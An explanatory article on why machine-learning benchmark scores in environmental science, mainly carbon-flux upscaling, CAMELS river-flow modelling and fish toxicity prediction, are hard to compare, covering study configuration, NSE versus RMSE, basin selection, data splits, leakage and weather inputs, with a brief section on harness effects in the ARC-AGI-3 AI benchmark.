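# Why machine-learning benchmark results in environmental science are hard to reproduce and compare

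## What a benchmark score depends on

Environmental scientists use machine learning to predict quantities that they can measure only slowly or only in a few places, such as the carbon a forest takes up, the water a river carries, or the concentration at which a chemical kills fish. A model learns from past measurements how such a quantity (the target) depends on variables that are easier to obtain (the inputs), and then predicts the target where nobody has measured it. To test the predictions, researchers hold back some of the measurements, have the model predict them, and summarize the errors in one number. A benchmark is a shared version of this test. It consists of a dataset, a task and a scoring rule, which different groups can use to find out which model predicts best.

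In practice, many groups build their own benchmarks. Two papers may then report scores for what looks like the same problem even though the researchers used different measurement sites, weather data or definitions of the target, so the better model may not have the higher score. Carbon-flux modelers make this complaint about their own field, where studies differ in sites, inputs, targets and evaluation.

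### Three prediction problems

A flux tower is a mast that measures the exchange of carbon, water and energy between an ecosystem and the air. It uses the eddy covariance method, in which sensors record the vertical wind and the gas concentration many times a second, and researchers calculate the flux from how the two vary together. For carbon, the result is the net ecosystem exchange (NEE), which researchers split into the carbon that respiration releases (RECO) and the carbon that photosynthesis takes up (GPP), so that NEE = RECO − GPP. Towers stand on a tiny part of the land surface, so researchers use inputs that are available everywhere, such as satellite images and weather data, to predict the fluxes elsewhere. This is called upscaling.

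River-flow models usually predict the daily flow at a gauge, mainly from the weather over the basin that drains to it. Much of this work uses CAMELS, a public US dataset of river flow, weather and catchment properties for 671 basins. A widely used model is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network for sequences. It can carry information forward over many days, so it can account for snow that will melt in spring, for example.

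Toxicity prediction uses a molecule's structure to estimate whether, or at what concentration, the molecule harms an organism. A common target is the concentration that kills half of the test animals within a fixed time. Animal tests are slow and expensive, and far more chemicals are in use than anyone has tested.

### The study configuration

Computing a score in any of these fields requires a series of choices. The study configuration is the full set of these choices, excluding the model itself, and it has six parts.

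| Choice | Carbon fluxes | River flow | Chemical toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and sites | which towers, which years | which basins, which years | which species, which test databases |
| Cleaning | whether to drop calm nights, when the method is unreliable; how to fill gaps | which faulty or incomplete records to drop | how to merge repeated tests of one chemical |
| Inputs | satellite images, weather, vegetation type | weather, catchment properties | a numerical description of the molecule |
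| Target | NEE, GPP or RECO; hourly, daily or monthly | flow as a volume, or as a depth of water over the basin | a lethal concentration, or a toxic/non-toxic label |
| Split | by year or by tower | by year or by basin | at random or by type of chemical |
| Metric | an error in flux units, or a relative score | a relative score | an error in log units, or the share of correct labels |

A site here is a place where the target is measured, such as a tower or a gauge. The split is the rule that divides the data into training and test sets. Hydrologists call a river model's weather inputs its forcing, and they can take them from any of several competing data products.

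Researchers in other fields have drawn up similar lists. *A Configuration-First Framework for Reproducible, Low-Code Machine Learning* (Strnad, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2025) presents software for locating devices by radio signals, in which a researcher declares the datasets, processing stages, models, training settings and evaluation criteria in files that anyone can read. *Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for showing people how to overturn an unfavourable automated decision, with separate layers for data, preprocessing, model, method and evaluation. Both lists include the model. When judging a reported gain, it is better to treat the model separately from the other items, because the question is how much of the gain comes from the model.

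Strnad and colleagues warn that preprocessing, hyperparameters (settings such as the size of a network, which researchers fix before training), library versions and random seeds can each change a study's conclusion. Hyperparameters and seeds fit naturally with the trained model. Software versions are harder to classify, because they can alter a result although no one would list them as a scientific choice. In earlier work that Strnad and colleagues review, Gundersen and colleagues ran one experiment on four machine-learning platforms and found statistically significant differences between the outcomes.

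### Why the model's share disappears

Write the score as a function of the model *m* and the configuration *c*:

$$s = f(m, c)$$

Suppose group A publishes $f(m_A, c_A)$ and group B later publishes $f(m_B, c_B)$. The difference between the two scores splits into two parts:

$$f(m_B,c_B) - f(m_A,c_A) = \underbrace{[f(m_B,c_B) - f(m_A,c_B)]}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{[f(m_A,c_B) - f(m_A,c_A)]}_{\text{configuration}}$$

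The term that appears in both brackets, $f(m_A, c_B)$, is the score of A's model under B's configuration. If neither group ran that combination, its value can't be determined from the two papers. The published difference is then one equation with two unknowns, the model's share and the configuration's share, and the model's share could be large, zero or negative and still be consistent with every published figure. Even if both configurations are carefully described, somebody still has to run the missing combination.

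The score difference can also be split into model and configuration parts using $f(m_B, c_A)$, the new model's score under the old configuration. The two splits attribute the same amount to the model only if changing the configuration shifts both models' scores equally, which can't be assumed. So even after the extra run, a claim that model B is better by a given amount holds only for a stated configuration.

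If the configurations match, the second bracket is zero and the scores are comparable, because they differ only through the models and chance variation in training. That variation can matter when the gain is small. Bouthillier and colleagues, whose work also appears in the review by Strnad and colleagues, measured how much results vary with data sampling, a network's starting values and the choice of hyperparameters. They argue that a sound comparison needs several trials.

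### RMSE, NSE and the spread of the target

Two metrics come up constantly. Let $y_i$ be the observations in the test set, $\hat{y}_i$ the predictions, $\bar{y}$ the mean of the observations and *n* their number. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared differences between prediction and observation, and the root mean square error (RMSE) is its square root:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}$$

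RMSE is the typical size of an error in the target's own units. The Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which comes from hydrology, sets the squared error against the squared spread of the observations around their mean:

$$\text{NSE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}(y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_{i}(y_i - \bar{y})^2} = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the observations. A perfect model scores 1. A model that does no better than predicting the mean every time scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0, with no lower limit. Machine-learning papers call the same formula R².

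The denominator, the target's variance, depends only on the test data, so a better model can score lower than a worse one tested elsewhere. Suppose model A has an MSE of 2 at two sites. At the first, the variance is 16 and the score is 1 − 2/16 = 0.875. At the second, the variance is 4 and the score is 1 − 2/4 = 0.50. A second group tests model B only at the second site, where it has an MSE of 1.8 and scores 1 − 1.8/4 = 0.55. Model B is more accurate than model A, but a reader who compares its score with the 0.875 that the first group published will conclude that it is much worse. To score 0.875 at the second site, model B would need an MSE of 0.5, a quarter of model A's.

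Here the missing term, model A's score at the second site, is known to be 0.50. The published difference of 0.55 − 0.875 = −0.325 therefore splits into +0.05 from the model and −0.375 from the configuration. The models can also be compared at the first site. If model B also had an MSE of 1.8 there, it would score 0.8875, and the model's share would shrink to +0.0125. The same 10% cut in squared error raises NSE four times as much at the site with the smaller variance.

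RMSE ranks the models correctly in this example (1.41 against 1.34), but only because model A's errors are equally large at both sites. Errors tend to be smaller where fluxes or flows are small, so a low RMSE may reflect the site more than the model. Metrics can also mislead in other ways, and two studies can differ in more than their sites.

### A case from general AI

In environmental science, crossed runs, which test the same models under each configuration, are often missing. ARC-AGI-3, a current benchmark for general-purpose AI models, has such runs for two configurations. It is a set of turn-based puzzle games that a model has to play without instructions. The configurations differ in their harness, the software that sends each frame to the model, passes its moves back to the game and controls how much of its history the model receives. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark,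 describes the two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Under the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% on the standard setup. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quoted these ARC Prize figures in November, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) set them beside those of rival models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2%, about 11 points above Astra, but comparing that score with Astra's adapter score would put Astra first. No fixed correction would convert one kind of score into the other, because the adapter added about 30 points for Astra and about 48 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon, which went from 49.8% to 97.5%.

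News reports had already compared scores from different setups in September, when the earlier GPT-6 Astra came out. They widely set its 99.9% against the 7.8% of a predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the first figure came from the adapter and the second from the standard harness, though TNW had printed the comparison itself. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra on the standard harness, where it reached 62.7%. The new model was still far better on that harness, but by 54.9 points rather than 92.1, and the other 37.2 points came with the change of setup.

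OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about which setup to use. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces Sol's low score to a harness that discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Replacing both features raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings its own products use, which benefits OpenAI but also reflects what customers get. ARC Prize argues that a plain harness makes comparisons between companies fairer. The two setups serve different purposes, and either works for comparing two models as long as both run on it.

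### Reproducible, replicable, comparable

Scientists use "reproducible" and "replicable" in conflicting ways. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) gives definitions meant for all fields. A result is reproducible if others obtain consistent computational results from the same input data, code, methods and conditions of analysis. It is replicable if studies that address the same question, each with its own data, reach consistent results. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results other people have confirmed, used the two terms the other way round until 2020. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped them to match other sciences, so a "replicated" badge awarded before mid-May 2020 means what a "reproduced" badge has meant since.

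The definitions still differ. ACM counts a computational result as replicated when an independent group obtains it using artifacts, such as code, that the group developed entirely by itself, whereas the National Academies' definition requires new data. Rewriting a model from scratch and running it on the original data does not clearly fit either definition. Ahmed and colleagues avoid this problem by using a scheme from Pineau and colleagues (2021) that classifies results by whether the code and the data are the same. A result is reproducible if it holds with the same code and data, replicable with the same code and different data, robust with different code and the same data, and generalizable when both differ.

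All of these terms describe what happens when somebody repeats one study, whereas comparability is a relation between two scores. Results can be fully reproducible without being comparable. Suppose both groups in the NSE example release their data and code. Anyone can then download the files and obtain exactly 0.875 for model A and 0.55 for model B, but the ranking these scores suggest is still wrong. Conversely, a laboratory that runs two models on confidential data under one configuration can compare them properly, even though no outsider can repeat the test.

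Replication is harder to judge than either, because new data in environmental science usually come from new sites. If a second group runs model A at the site with the smaller variance, the NSE drops from 0.875 to 0.50 while the RMSE stays the same. The replication would appear to have failed if judged by NSE, but to have succeeded perfectly if judged by RMSE. The National Academies make the general point that the choice of standard can affect whether a result counts as replicated, and that a failure to replicate doesn't necessarily mean anything was wrong with the original study.

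Open code and data help with comparison by letting another group run the missing test, such as an older model under a newer model's conditions or the reverse. But that group needs the original configuration, which often may not be recoverable. The National Academies note that researchers make many decisions about data selection and code settings during a study, and most scientists do not use the tools that could record them. The group may therefore have to guess some of the original conditions.

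## Different sites, samples and train/test splits

Two papers that use the same public dataset can report scores from different tests, because researchers rarely use all of a dataset. They drop some sites, choose which years to include, and divide the rest into training and test data. A group that wants to rerun the test may have to guess at these choices, even with the same files.

### What researchers mean by CAMELS

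The 671 CAMELS basins range from 4 to 25,000 km², and dams and other human works have relatively little effect on their flow. The usual benchmark keeps 531 of them, leaving out basins larger than 2,000 km² and basins whose area estimates disagree by more than 10%. In *The Proper Care and Feeding of CAMELS*, Gauch, Mai and Lin (2019) took this subset from earlier studies, including Newman et al. (2017).

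A wrong area distorts the data because hydrologists divide the volume of water passing the gauge by the area of the basin. This gives the flow as a depth, which they can set against rainfall. If the area is too small, the recorded depth is too large by the same factor every day. Suppose that the recorded depth is 10% too large, that a model predicts the true depth perfectly, and that the true daily flow has a mean equal to its standard deviation σ. The mean squared error is then 0.1² × 2σ² = 0.02σ², the variance of the recorded flow is 1.1² × σ² = 1.21σ², and

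$$\text{NSE} = 1 - \frac{0.02}{1.21} \approx 0.983$$

If the depth were 50% too large, the NSE would fall to 0.78. Dropping such basins should therefore raise the score, but most of the gain would come from basins far beyond the 10% threshold. The effect is weaker when the model has trained on the same basin, because it can learn the wrong factor.

Some studies use a smaller version of CAMELS to suit their particular needs. To study dams, Ouyang, Lawson and colleagues (2021), in *Continental-scale streamflow modeling of basins with reservoirs*, assembled 3,557 basins with complete flow records from 1990 to 2009. These include 523 of the usual 531 CAMELS basins, which they used for comparison with earlier work. Gauch, Kratzert and colleagues (2020), in *Rainfall–Runoff Prediction at Multiple Timescales with a Single Long Short-Term Memory Network*, predicted hourly as well as daily flow, and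 only 516 of the 531 basins had hourly gauge records.

In *MC-LSTM*, Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues (2021) modified an LSTM so that it cannot create or destroy water. They compared it with ten versions of traditional hydrological models. To avoid suspicion that they had set up the competing models poorly, they used results from groups experienced with those models, so they could use only the 447 basins for which all of these models had results.

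*Process-Aware AI for Rainfall–Runoff Modeling* (Farmani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) has the smallest and most recent sample, 15 basins picked to span five climate regions. The team trained 20 variants of its model separately for each basin, with 40 training runs per variant. The total of 12,000 runs may be one reason why the team didn't use more basins.

| Study | Basins | Reason for the selection | Training years | Test years |
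|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauch, Mai and Lin | 531 | reliable basin areas | up to nine, from October 1999 | October 1989 – September 1999 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 523 | also in the authors' larger collection | 1990–1999 | 2000–2009 |
| Gauch, Kratzert and colleagues | 516 | hourly flow records | October 1990 – September 2003 | October 2008 – September 2018 |
| Hoedt and colleagues | 447 | results from all rival models | October 1999 – September 2008 | October 1989 – September 1999 |
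| Farmani and colleagues | 15 | five climate regions | 1987–2004 | 2004–2014 |

The papers also use different years for training and testing. Ouyang and colleagues trained on the 1990s and tested on the 2000s, while Hoedt and colleagues did almost the reverse. Readers can't tell from the dates alone which arrangement gives the higher score, because a decade with more floods has a larger variance, which raises the NSE for a given error, but also tends to bring larger errors. Gauch, Kratzert and colleagues started their test period five years after their training period ended, which gives gradual changes in a basin more time to worsen the predictions. The length of the training period can also be unclear. The main text of *MC-LSTM* mentions ten years of training data, but the dates in its appendix span nine.

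### How far the choice of basins can move a score

River-flow papers usually report the median NSE over all basins, so there is a rough limit to how much filtering out basins can change the reported score. Dropping *k* basins can move the median by at most *k*/2 places in the ranking. For the standard LSTM that Hoedt and colleagues tested, the middle half of the basins scored between 0.676 and 0.835. If the scores of all 531 basins have a similar spread, neighbouring scores near the median are about 0.0006 apart.

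Going from 531 basins to 523 could then change the median by about 0.002, and going to 516 by less than 0.005, which are both harmless differences. Going to 447 could change it by 0.025, but only if all 84 missing basins were on the same side of the median. A change of that size would exceed the gap between the two neural networks in the same study (0.763 for the standard LSTM and 0.744 for the water-conserving one). By the same reasoning, the original cut from 671 to 531 could have changed the median by at most about 0.03.

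That first cut fairly clearly raises the score in three ways. It removes basins with doubtful areas. It also removes large basins, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their model does badly on large basins in the central US because it treats each basin as uniform. Finally, it seems to remove heavily dammed basins. CAMELS has 32 basins whose reservoirs can hold at least a tenth of a year's flow, and judging by the group sizes they report, only 16 of these remain among their 523. In their full collection, such basins had a median NSE of 0.64, against 0.79 for basins with smaller reservoirs.

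It is harder to guess whether the other subsets raise or lower scores. The selections of 523 and 447 basins probably raise them slightly, if they have any effect, because a requirement for complete records may favour well-maintained gauges and modelers may have failed to produce results for the most difficult basins. There is no obvious reason why basins with hourly records should be easier or harder to model. The 15 basins were chosen for variety, which may give dry regions more weight than they have in CAMELS as a whole. This would lower the score, because river-flow models tend to perform worse in dry regions.

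With so few basins, however, chance matters more than direction. If 15 basins were drawn at random from a set with the spread of scores given above, the standard error of their median would be about 0.04, so two such samples could easily differ by 0.05 for the same model. This doesn't undermine the comparison within the study, because Farmani and colleagues ran an LSTM on the same 15 basins. Its median was 0.80 on a relative score related to NSE, against 0.77 for their best model. But neither number is comparable with a median over 531 basins.

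Using basins in another country can change a model's score more than any of these filters. In earlier work that Ouyang and colleagues cite, the same model, trained the same way, reached an NSE of 0.84 on 670 British basins and 0.74 on the American basins in CAMELS. They think better European weather data may explain the difference. A new model that scored 0.80 in Britain would appear to beat the American result, even though it did worse than the old model on British basins.

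### When the sample decides which model wins

The choice of sites affects how hard the test is and how much a model can learn. Some models benefit more than others from additional data.

Gauch, Mai and Lin measured how accuracy depends on the amount of training data. They trained a variant of the LSTM and XGBoost, which builds a long series of decision trees, each correcting the errors left by the ones before. The training sets covered random subsets of 13, 26, 53 and 265 basins and all 531, with three, six or nine years of data. They summarized each result by the area under the cumulative distribution of NSE, which is roughly the average amount by which basins fall short of a perfect 1. This shortfall fell from 0.58 to 0.30 for the LSTM and from 0.64 to 0.38 for XGBoost between the smallest and largest training sets. The two models were about equally accurate on small training sets, but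 the LSTM was clearly better on large ones.

Training set size may help to explain a conflict between two earlier studies. One found XGBoost more accurate than LSTMs on 46 watersheds around Lake Erie, while the other used LSTMs with great success on the 531 CAMELS basins. Gauch, Mai and Lin warn that the two can't be compared directly, because the region and the form of the weather data also differed. But their own experiment shows that both findings could be right for the size of training set each study used.

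The best settings for a model also depend on the sample. The LSTM variant did best when given only the previous 10 days of weather if it was trained on 13 basins and three years of data, compared with 365 days if it was trained on the full training set. Hoedt and colleagues found that an LSTM with 128 memory cells worked slightly better on their 447 basins than one with the 256 cells that earlier studies had used on 531. Rerunning an old model on new sites with its old settings may therefore make it look worse than it is.

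When the sample, code and settings are all available, researchers can reproduce an earlier result quite closely. Gauch, Mai and Lin started from the published code for the LSTM variant and got within 0.01 of the original median NSE.

### Five criteria for fish toxicity studies

River-flow researchers at least start from common files. Researchers who predict the acute toxicity of chemicals to fish often don't, and Schür, Schirmer and Baity-Jesi (2025) reviewed their recent work in *On the comparability between studies in predictive ecotoxicology*. They set out five criteria for a meaningful comparison between independent studies:

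1. The studies use identical datasets, covering the same chemicals and species.
2. They clean the data in the same way.
3. They divide it into the same training and test sets.
4. They define their metrics clearly, since even R² has several formulas that can give different results.
5. They share their code and data.

No two of the reviewed studies met all five criteria. *On the Comparability of Studies in Predictive Ecotoxicology*, the preprint of the review, presents the first four as successive obstacles to comparison. Studies use different datasets, and those that share one may clean it differently, split it differently after the same cleaning, or report different metrics on the same splits. A single mismatch makes two studies incomparable, even if they match on everything else.

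Data cleaning involves scientific disagreements. Some test records give a lethal concentration higher than the amount of the chemical that can dissolve in water, which should be impossible. One option is to delete these records. The EnviroTox database keeps them but marks those where the lethal concentration is more than five times the solubility. *A benchmark dataset for machine learning in ecotoxicology* (Schür, Gasser and colleagues, 2023) keeps them without any such filter, because both the solubility and the lethal concentration are uncertain estimates. These rules are all defensible, but they leave different sets of chemicals to predict. The records are likely to be among the noisiest, so deleting them would probably make the scores look better.

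The finding that no two studies match doesn't mean that any one study is unsound. The criteria may also be stricter than some comparisons need. Comparing finished models to see which predicts best requires the same test set but not the same training data, because the ability to use more data is a legitimate advantage. Ouyang and colleagues trained one LSTM on their 523 CAMELS basins and another on all 3,557 basins, then tested both on the 523. Both had a median NSE of 0.75, so the additional training basins didn't improve performance for the typical CAMELS basin. This comparison is useful even though the training sets differ by design. Comparing learning methods, however, does require matching training data.

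The fifth criterion is of another kind, since open code and data only allow somebody else to check whether the other four hold.

### Test sets that double as validation sets

The preprint of the toxicity review adds that researchers often also use the test set as a validation set. Normally the validation set is a third portion of the data, which researchers use to compare model settings and choose the best. They then compute the final score on the test set, which they have not used to make any decisions.

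If a group also uses the test set to choose a model's settings, the reported score is too high, even though the model never trained on that set. Suppose the group tries ten equally good settings whose test scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02. If these chance deviations are independent and roughly normal, the best of the ten scores will on average be 0.03 above the true value. With forty settings, the bias grows to 0.04. Testing the chosen setting on fresh data would remove the bias.

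The bias also depends on how much each model is tuned. A group that tunes its new model forty times and runs an older one once, with default settings, will tend to find an improvement where none exists. Farmani and colleagues also had 40 runs to choose from for each basin and model variant, but they avoided this problem by choosing runs by their scores on data from 1980–1987 and reporting their scores on data from 2004–2014.

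### Random, temporal and spatial splits

Even with a proper validation set, the score depends on the kind of split. In a table of daily flows, for example, each row might be one day at one gauge. For a random split, a researcher shuffles all the rows and sets aside perhaps a fifth of them for testing. For a temporal split, the researcher picks a date, then trains on the rows before it and tests on the rows after it, or the reverse. For a spatial split, the researcher divides the gauges instead of the rows, so that all the rows from a given gauge are in either the training set or the test set. Each rule also has a cross-validation version, in which the researcher divides the data into several parts by the same rule and uses each part once as the test set.

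Each of these rules tests a different use of the model. A random split tests how well it fills gaps in a record, where data from the days around a missing day are usually available. A temporal split tests how well it predicts other years at gauges it already knows, and a spatial split tests how well it predicts where there is no gauge. For the results discussed so far, all five CAMELS studies in the table above use temporal splits with the same basins in training and testing, so their scores are little evidence of how well the models would work on rivers without gauges.

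Ouyang and colleagues also tested how well their model transfers. They trained it on about half of the basins without dams, using data from the 1990s, and tested it on data from the 2000s in three settings: the same basins, the other half of the undammed basins, and basins with small reservoirs. The first test changed only the years, the second also changed the basins, and the third also changed how the rivers behave. They repeated this with other groups of basins and found that models transferred from one kind of basin to another failed badly. A model trained only on CAMELS also did poorly on basins with more human influence, although its median NSE on the CAMELS basins was 0.75.

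A random split tends to give the highest score of the three, because measurements that are close in time or space resemble each other. Let ρ be the correlation between a test measurement and the nearest training measurement, and imagine a model that has learned nothing about weather, soil or plants. It simply takes the nearest training value and moves it part of the way towards the mean, by the factor ρ. The mean squared error of this prediction is σ²(1 − ρ²), so

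$$\text{NSE} = 1 - (1 - \rho^2) = \rho^2$$

With a correlation of 0.9, the model scores 0.81 without representing the process at all. If a spatial split removes all the neighbours and the correlation falls to 0.1, the score falls to 0.01. A real model doesn't explicitly copy neighbouring values, but a flexible one can learn to do much the same if its inputs identify the place or date, either directly or through a distinctive combination of values.

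### Repeated tests of the same chemical

In toxicity data, the "neighbours" are repeated measurements. Laboratories may test one chemical on one species many times, and a single experiment often produces several rows because researchers count the dead fish after 24, 48, 72 and 96 hours. Suppose an experiment contributes four rows and a random split puts 17% of all rows in the test set. If one of the four rows is in the test set, the chance that the other three are there too is about 0.17³, or 0.5%. The training set therefore contains another result from the same experiment more than 99% of the time.

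Gasser, Schür and colleagues (2024) compared a random split of this size with a split by chemical, which keeps all tests of a chemical on the same side. Their data covered 1,905 chemicals and 140 fish species, and they trained four kinds of model to predict the logarithm of the lethal concentration. The results depended strongly on the split but hardly at all on which of six numerical descriptions of the molecules the models used. Under the split by chemical, the best models had an RMSE of about 0.9 on the logarithmic scale, so a typical prediction was off by a factor of eight.

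The models' tuned settings show where the advantage of the random split came from. LASSO, one of the four, is a linear model with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful inputs to zero. The penalties that worked best were between 0.006 and 0.1 with the split by chemical, but 0.00025 or less with the random split, so the model kept many more inputs. Gasser and colleagues read this as an attempt to memorize the training data. The tree-based models also tended to grow deeper trees under the random split, though less consistently. Validation could not prevent this, because researchers who split at random normally build the validation data the same way, so memorizing improves validation scores too.

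A split by chemical can still put similar chemicals in both the training and test sets, such as two pesticides that differ by a few atoms. Schür and colleagues therefore also offer splits by scaffold, the core structure that related molecules share. The right split depends on which chemicals a regulator wants to assess. A scaffold split would be too severe a test for predictions about a close relative of well-studied substances, while even a split by chemical would be too easy if the regulator is assessing a new class of compounds.

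### Can a spatial split be too strict?

Researchers who make environmental maps openly disagree about the same question. Ploton and colleagues measured the inflation in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (2020). They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on an inventory of 11.8 million trees in central Africa to predict forest biomass from satellite images and environmental data. The model explained more than half of the variation in biomass when they tested it with a random split, but had almost no predictive power when they kept the test data at a distance from the training data. They concluded that random splits, a common way of validating maps, can make a model look good even when its inputs have little to do with biomass.

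Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues replied a year later in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* (2021). They argue that a map's accuracy is its average error over the mapped area, much of which may lie close to measured locations. A spatial split removes these nearby measurements from the training data, although the finished map uses them. In their numerical experiment on biomass, ordinary cross-validation came closer to the true accuracy than spatial cross-validation. Ordinary cross-validation had problems when the samples were strongly clustered, but spatial cross-validation did worse even then. They recommend checking a map with a separate random sample of locations, which gives an unbiased estimate without assuming anything about how similar neighbouring places are.

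The formula for the neighbour-copying model shows how both sides can be partly right. Suppose that plots are clustered, so that under a random split a test plot has a correlation of 0.9 with the nearest training plot. Under a spatial split, that correlation is only 0.1. A typical location on the map is somewhat further from the nearest plot than in the random split, and its correlation with that plot is 0.8. The NSE is then 0.81 under the random split, 0.01 under the spatial split and about 0.64 over the map, so the random split overestimates the map's accuracy and the spatial split underestimates it by much more. If most of the map were far from any plot, the spatial split would be closer to the truth.

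The right split depends on where people will use the predictions. The test locations should be about as far from the training locations as those places are. Wadoux and colleagues have the stronger argument when the aim is to estimate the accuracy of a map of a well-sampled region. But their preferred remedy, a new random sample, is rarely practical for flux towers or river gauges, which are expensive and nobody places at random. A model meant for regions without measurements has to be tested on regions it wasn't trained on. Ploton and colleagues also make a point that holds however accurate the map is. If a model does well only near its training plots, it is mainly interpolating between them, and the satellite images add little.

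### Data leakage

Many of these problems are forms of data leakage. Leakage occurs when data collection, sampling or processing creates a link between the inputs and the target that won't exist in the situation the study makes claims about. It usually makes a model look better than it is. Kapoor and Narayanan have surveyed the problem across the sciences, and Gasser and colleagues cite a count, as of 2023, of 329 affected papers in 17 research fields. The count includes only reported errors, so the true number is probably higher, and we can't tell from it what fraction of all papers leakage affects.

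Test data can leak into training when repeated measurements fall on both sides of a split. Leakage can also happen before the split, for instance if a researcher uses the whole dataset to select inputs or to compute the averages for rescaling them, because the test data then influence the model. Gasser and colleagues guarded against this by using only the training data to decide which parts of a molecule's description were informative, so they kept 143 elements of one description under the random split and 141 under the split by chemical. Leakage also occurs when an input would not be available in practice or is itself a consequence of the target.

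Splitting by time doesn't always prevent leakage either. Hoedt and colleagues also tested their network on a simulated frictionless pendulum, comparing it with a type of network designed for such systems. The pendulum repeats the same motion forever, so they point out that the other network's training data may already have included states from the later, supposedly unseen part of the series. Rivers repeat themselves less exactly, but a target with a strong seasonal cycle poses a milder version of the problem, because a model that had learned only the average for each calendar day could do quite well in a year outside its training data.

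Whether overlap between the training and test sets counts as leakage depends on what the authors claim. Suppose the training set contains tests of a pesticide on trout and the test set contains tests of the same pesticide on carp. This is leakage if the authors claim to predict the toxicity of untested chemicals, but it is the right test if they claim to extend known results from one species to another.

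### Invalid scores and incomparable scores

A leaky score is invalid, while a score from a different set of basins can be valid but still mislead a reader who compares papers. A score is invalid if it doesn't estimate what it is reported to estimate, as when a random split of repeated measurements is used to support a claim about new chemicals. Hoedt and colleagues report 0.763 for an LSTM on 447 basins, and Ouyang and colleagues report 0.75 for one on 523 basins. Neither score has this flaw, because each fairly estimates how well the model predicts other years in its own set of basins. The difference of 0.013 between them has no clear meaning, however, because the basins, the years and the weather data all changed.

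Scores from identical study configurations can also be invalid, and may then rank the models wrongly. Suppose that half of the variance in a target comes from processes that work the same way everywhere, 30% from lasting differences between sites, and 20% from noise. Model P learns the general processes completely but nothing about individual sites, so its NSE is 0.5 under any split. Model M learns enough of the general processes to explain only 30% of the variance, but memorizes the peculiarities of every training site. Under a random split it scores 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, higher than P. At new sites, what it memorized doesn't help, and it scores at most 0.3.

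If the goal is to predict fluxes or flows at unmeasured sites, the random split ranked the wrong model first, even though the models were compared under the same conditions. Shared code and an agreed benchmark with that split would not help, because every group that used them would get the same wrong ranking. Correcting an invalid score like this requires a new split, and any model whose settings were chosen under the old split has to be tuned again. When two scores are valid but come from different configurations, running one of the models under the other's conditions is enough to compare them.

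## Different input variables and weather products

Two groups can use the same basins, years and data split but give their models different weather data. Rain gauges measure only scattered points in a river basin, so the makers of weather products estimate the rest with interpolation, satellite data or weather models, each in their own way. CAMELS includes three of these products for every basin (Daymet, Maurer and NLDAS), so even modelers who work from the same download have to choose their weather inputs, known as forcing. To measure how much that choice matters, researchers have to change the weather data and keep the model the same.

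### One network, seven sets of weather data

Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2021) ran this experiment in *A note on leveraging synergy in multiple meteorological data sets*, using an LSTM on the usual 531 basins. Each of the three weather products supplies the same five daily variables: precipitation, maximum and minimum temperature, vapour pressure and solar radiation. They trained the network on each product alone, on each pair and on all three together, and repeated every case ten times with different random starting weights. They kept the catchment properties, the network's settings and the training and test years the same.

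| Weather products | Median NSE, average of ten single networks |
|---|---|
| NLDAS | 0.72 |
| Maurer | 0.73 |
| Daymet | 0.74 |
| Maurer + Daymet | 0.77 |
| NLDAS + Maurer | 0.77 |
| NLDAS + Daymet | 0.79 |
| all three | 0.80 |

The ten runs in each case differed by only a few thousandths, so chance in training can't explain a range of 0.08. The team also averaged the predictions of the ten networks, which raised the median to 0.77 for the best single product and 0.82 for all three. One paper's 0.74 and another's 0.82 may therefore come from the same LSTM, with 0.06 of the difference due to the weather data and 0.02 due to the averaging.

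The combined version beat the best single-product version in 351 of the 531 basins. This comparison is demanding because the best product varies from basin to basin, and nobody knows in advance which product will be best. The combined version beat the Daymet-only version in 443 basins.

Modelers can't easily tell beforehand which weather product will give the best score. In an earlier comparison with weather stations, cited by Kratzert and colleagues, Maurer tended to be closest to the measurements, while Daymet had the largest average errors in precipitation nationwide. Yet Daymet did slightly better than Maurer in the LSTM, perhaps because a network can learn to correct a constant bias, though the difference was not statistically significant with the averaged networks. Combining products tended to help more where they disagreed more. A group of basins in the Rocky Mountains was an exception.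 NLDAS disagreed with the other two products there but still gave good flow simulations, so discarding it because it disagreed would have removed useful data.

### A one-day shift between rainfall records

Weather products sometimes assign the same rain to different days. Kratzert and colleagues found that in 325 of the 531 basins, Maurer's rainfall matched Daymet's better when they shifted Maurer's one day later. The products probably define a day differently. Many American observers read their rain gauges at about seven in the morning, so most of the rain they record for Tuesday fell on Monday.

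Weather products differ in how they assign a gauge reading to calendar days. Suppose a gauge holds 24 mm at 7 a.m. on Tuesday. Early versions of Daymet left the whole amount on Tuesday. Version 4, described in *Gridded daily weather data for North America with comprehensive uncertainty quantification* (Thornton, Shrestha and colleagues, 2021), moves all of it to Monday. The method behind Maurer assumes that the rain fell evenly over the 24 hours, which puts 17 mm on Monday and 7 mm on Tuesday. In *Time of Observation Adjustments to Daily Station Precipitation*, Oyler and Nicholas summed hourly records from 15 stations in the eastern US into two sets of daily totals, one from 7 a.m. to 7 a.m. and the other from midnight to midnight. The correlation between the two daily series was only 0.37, although they came from the same gauges.

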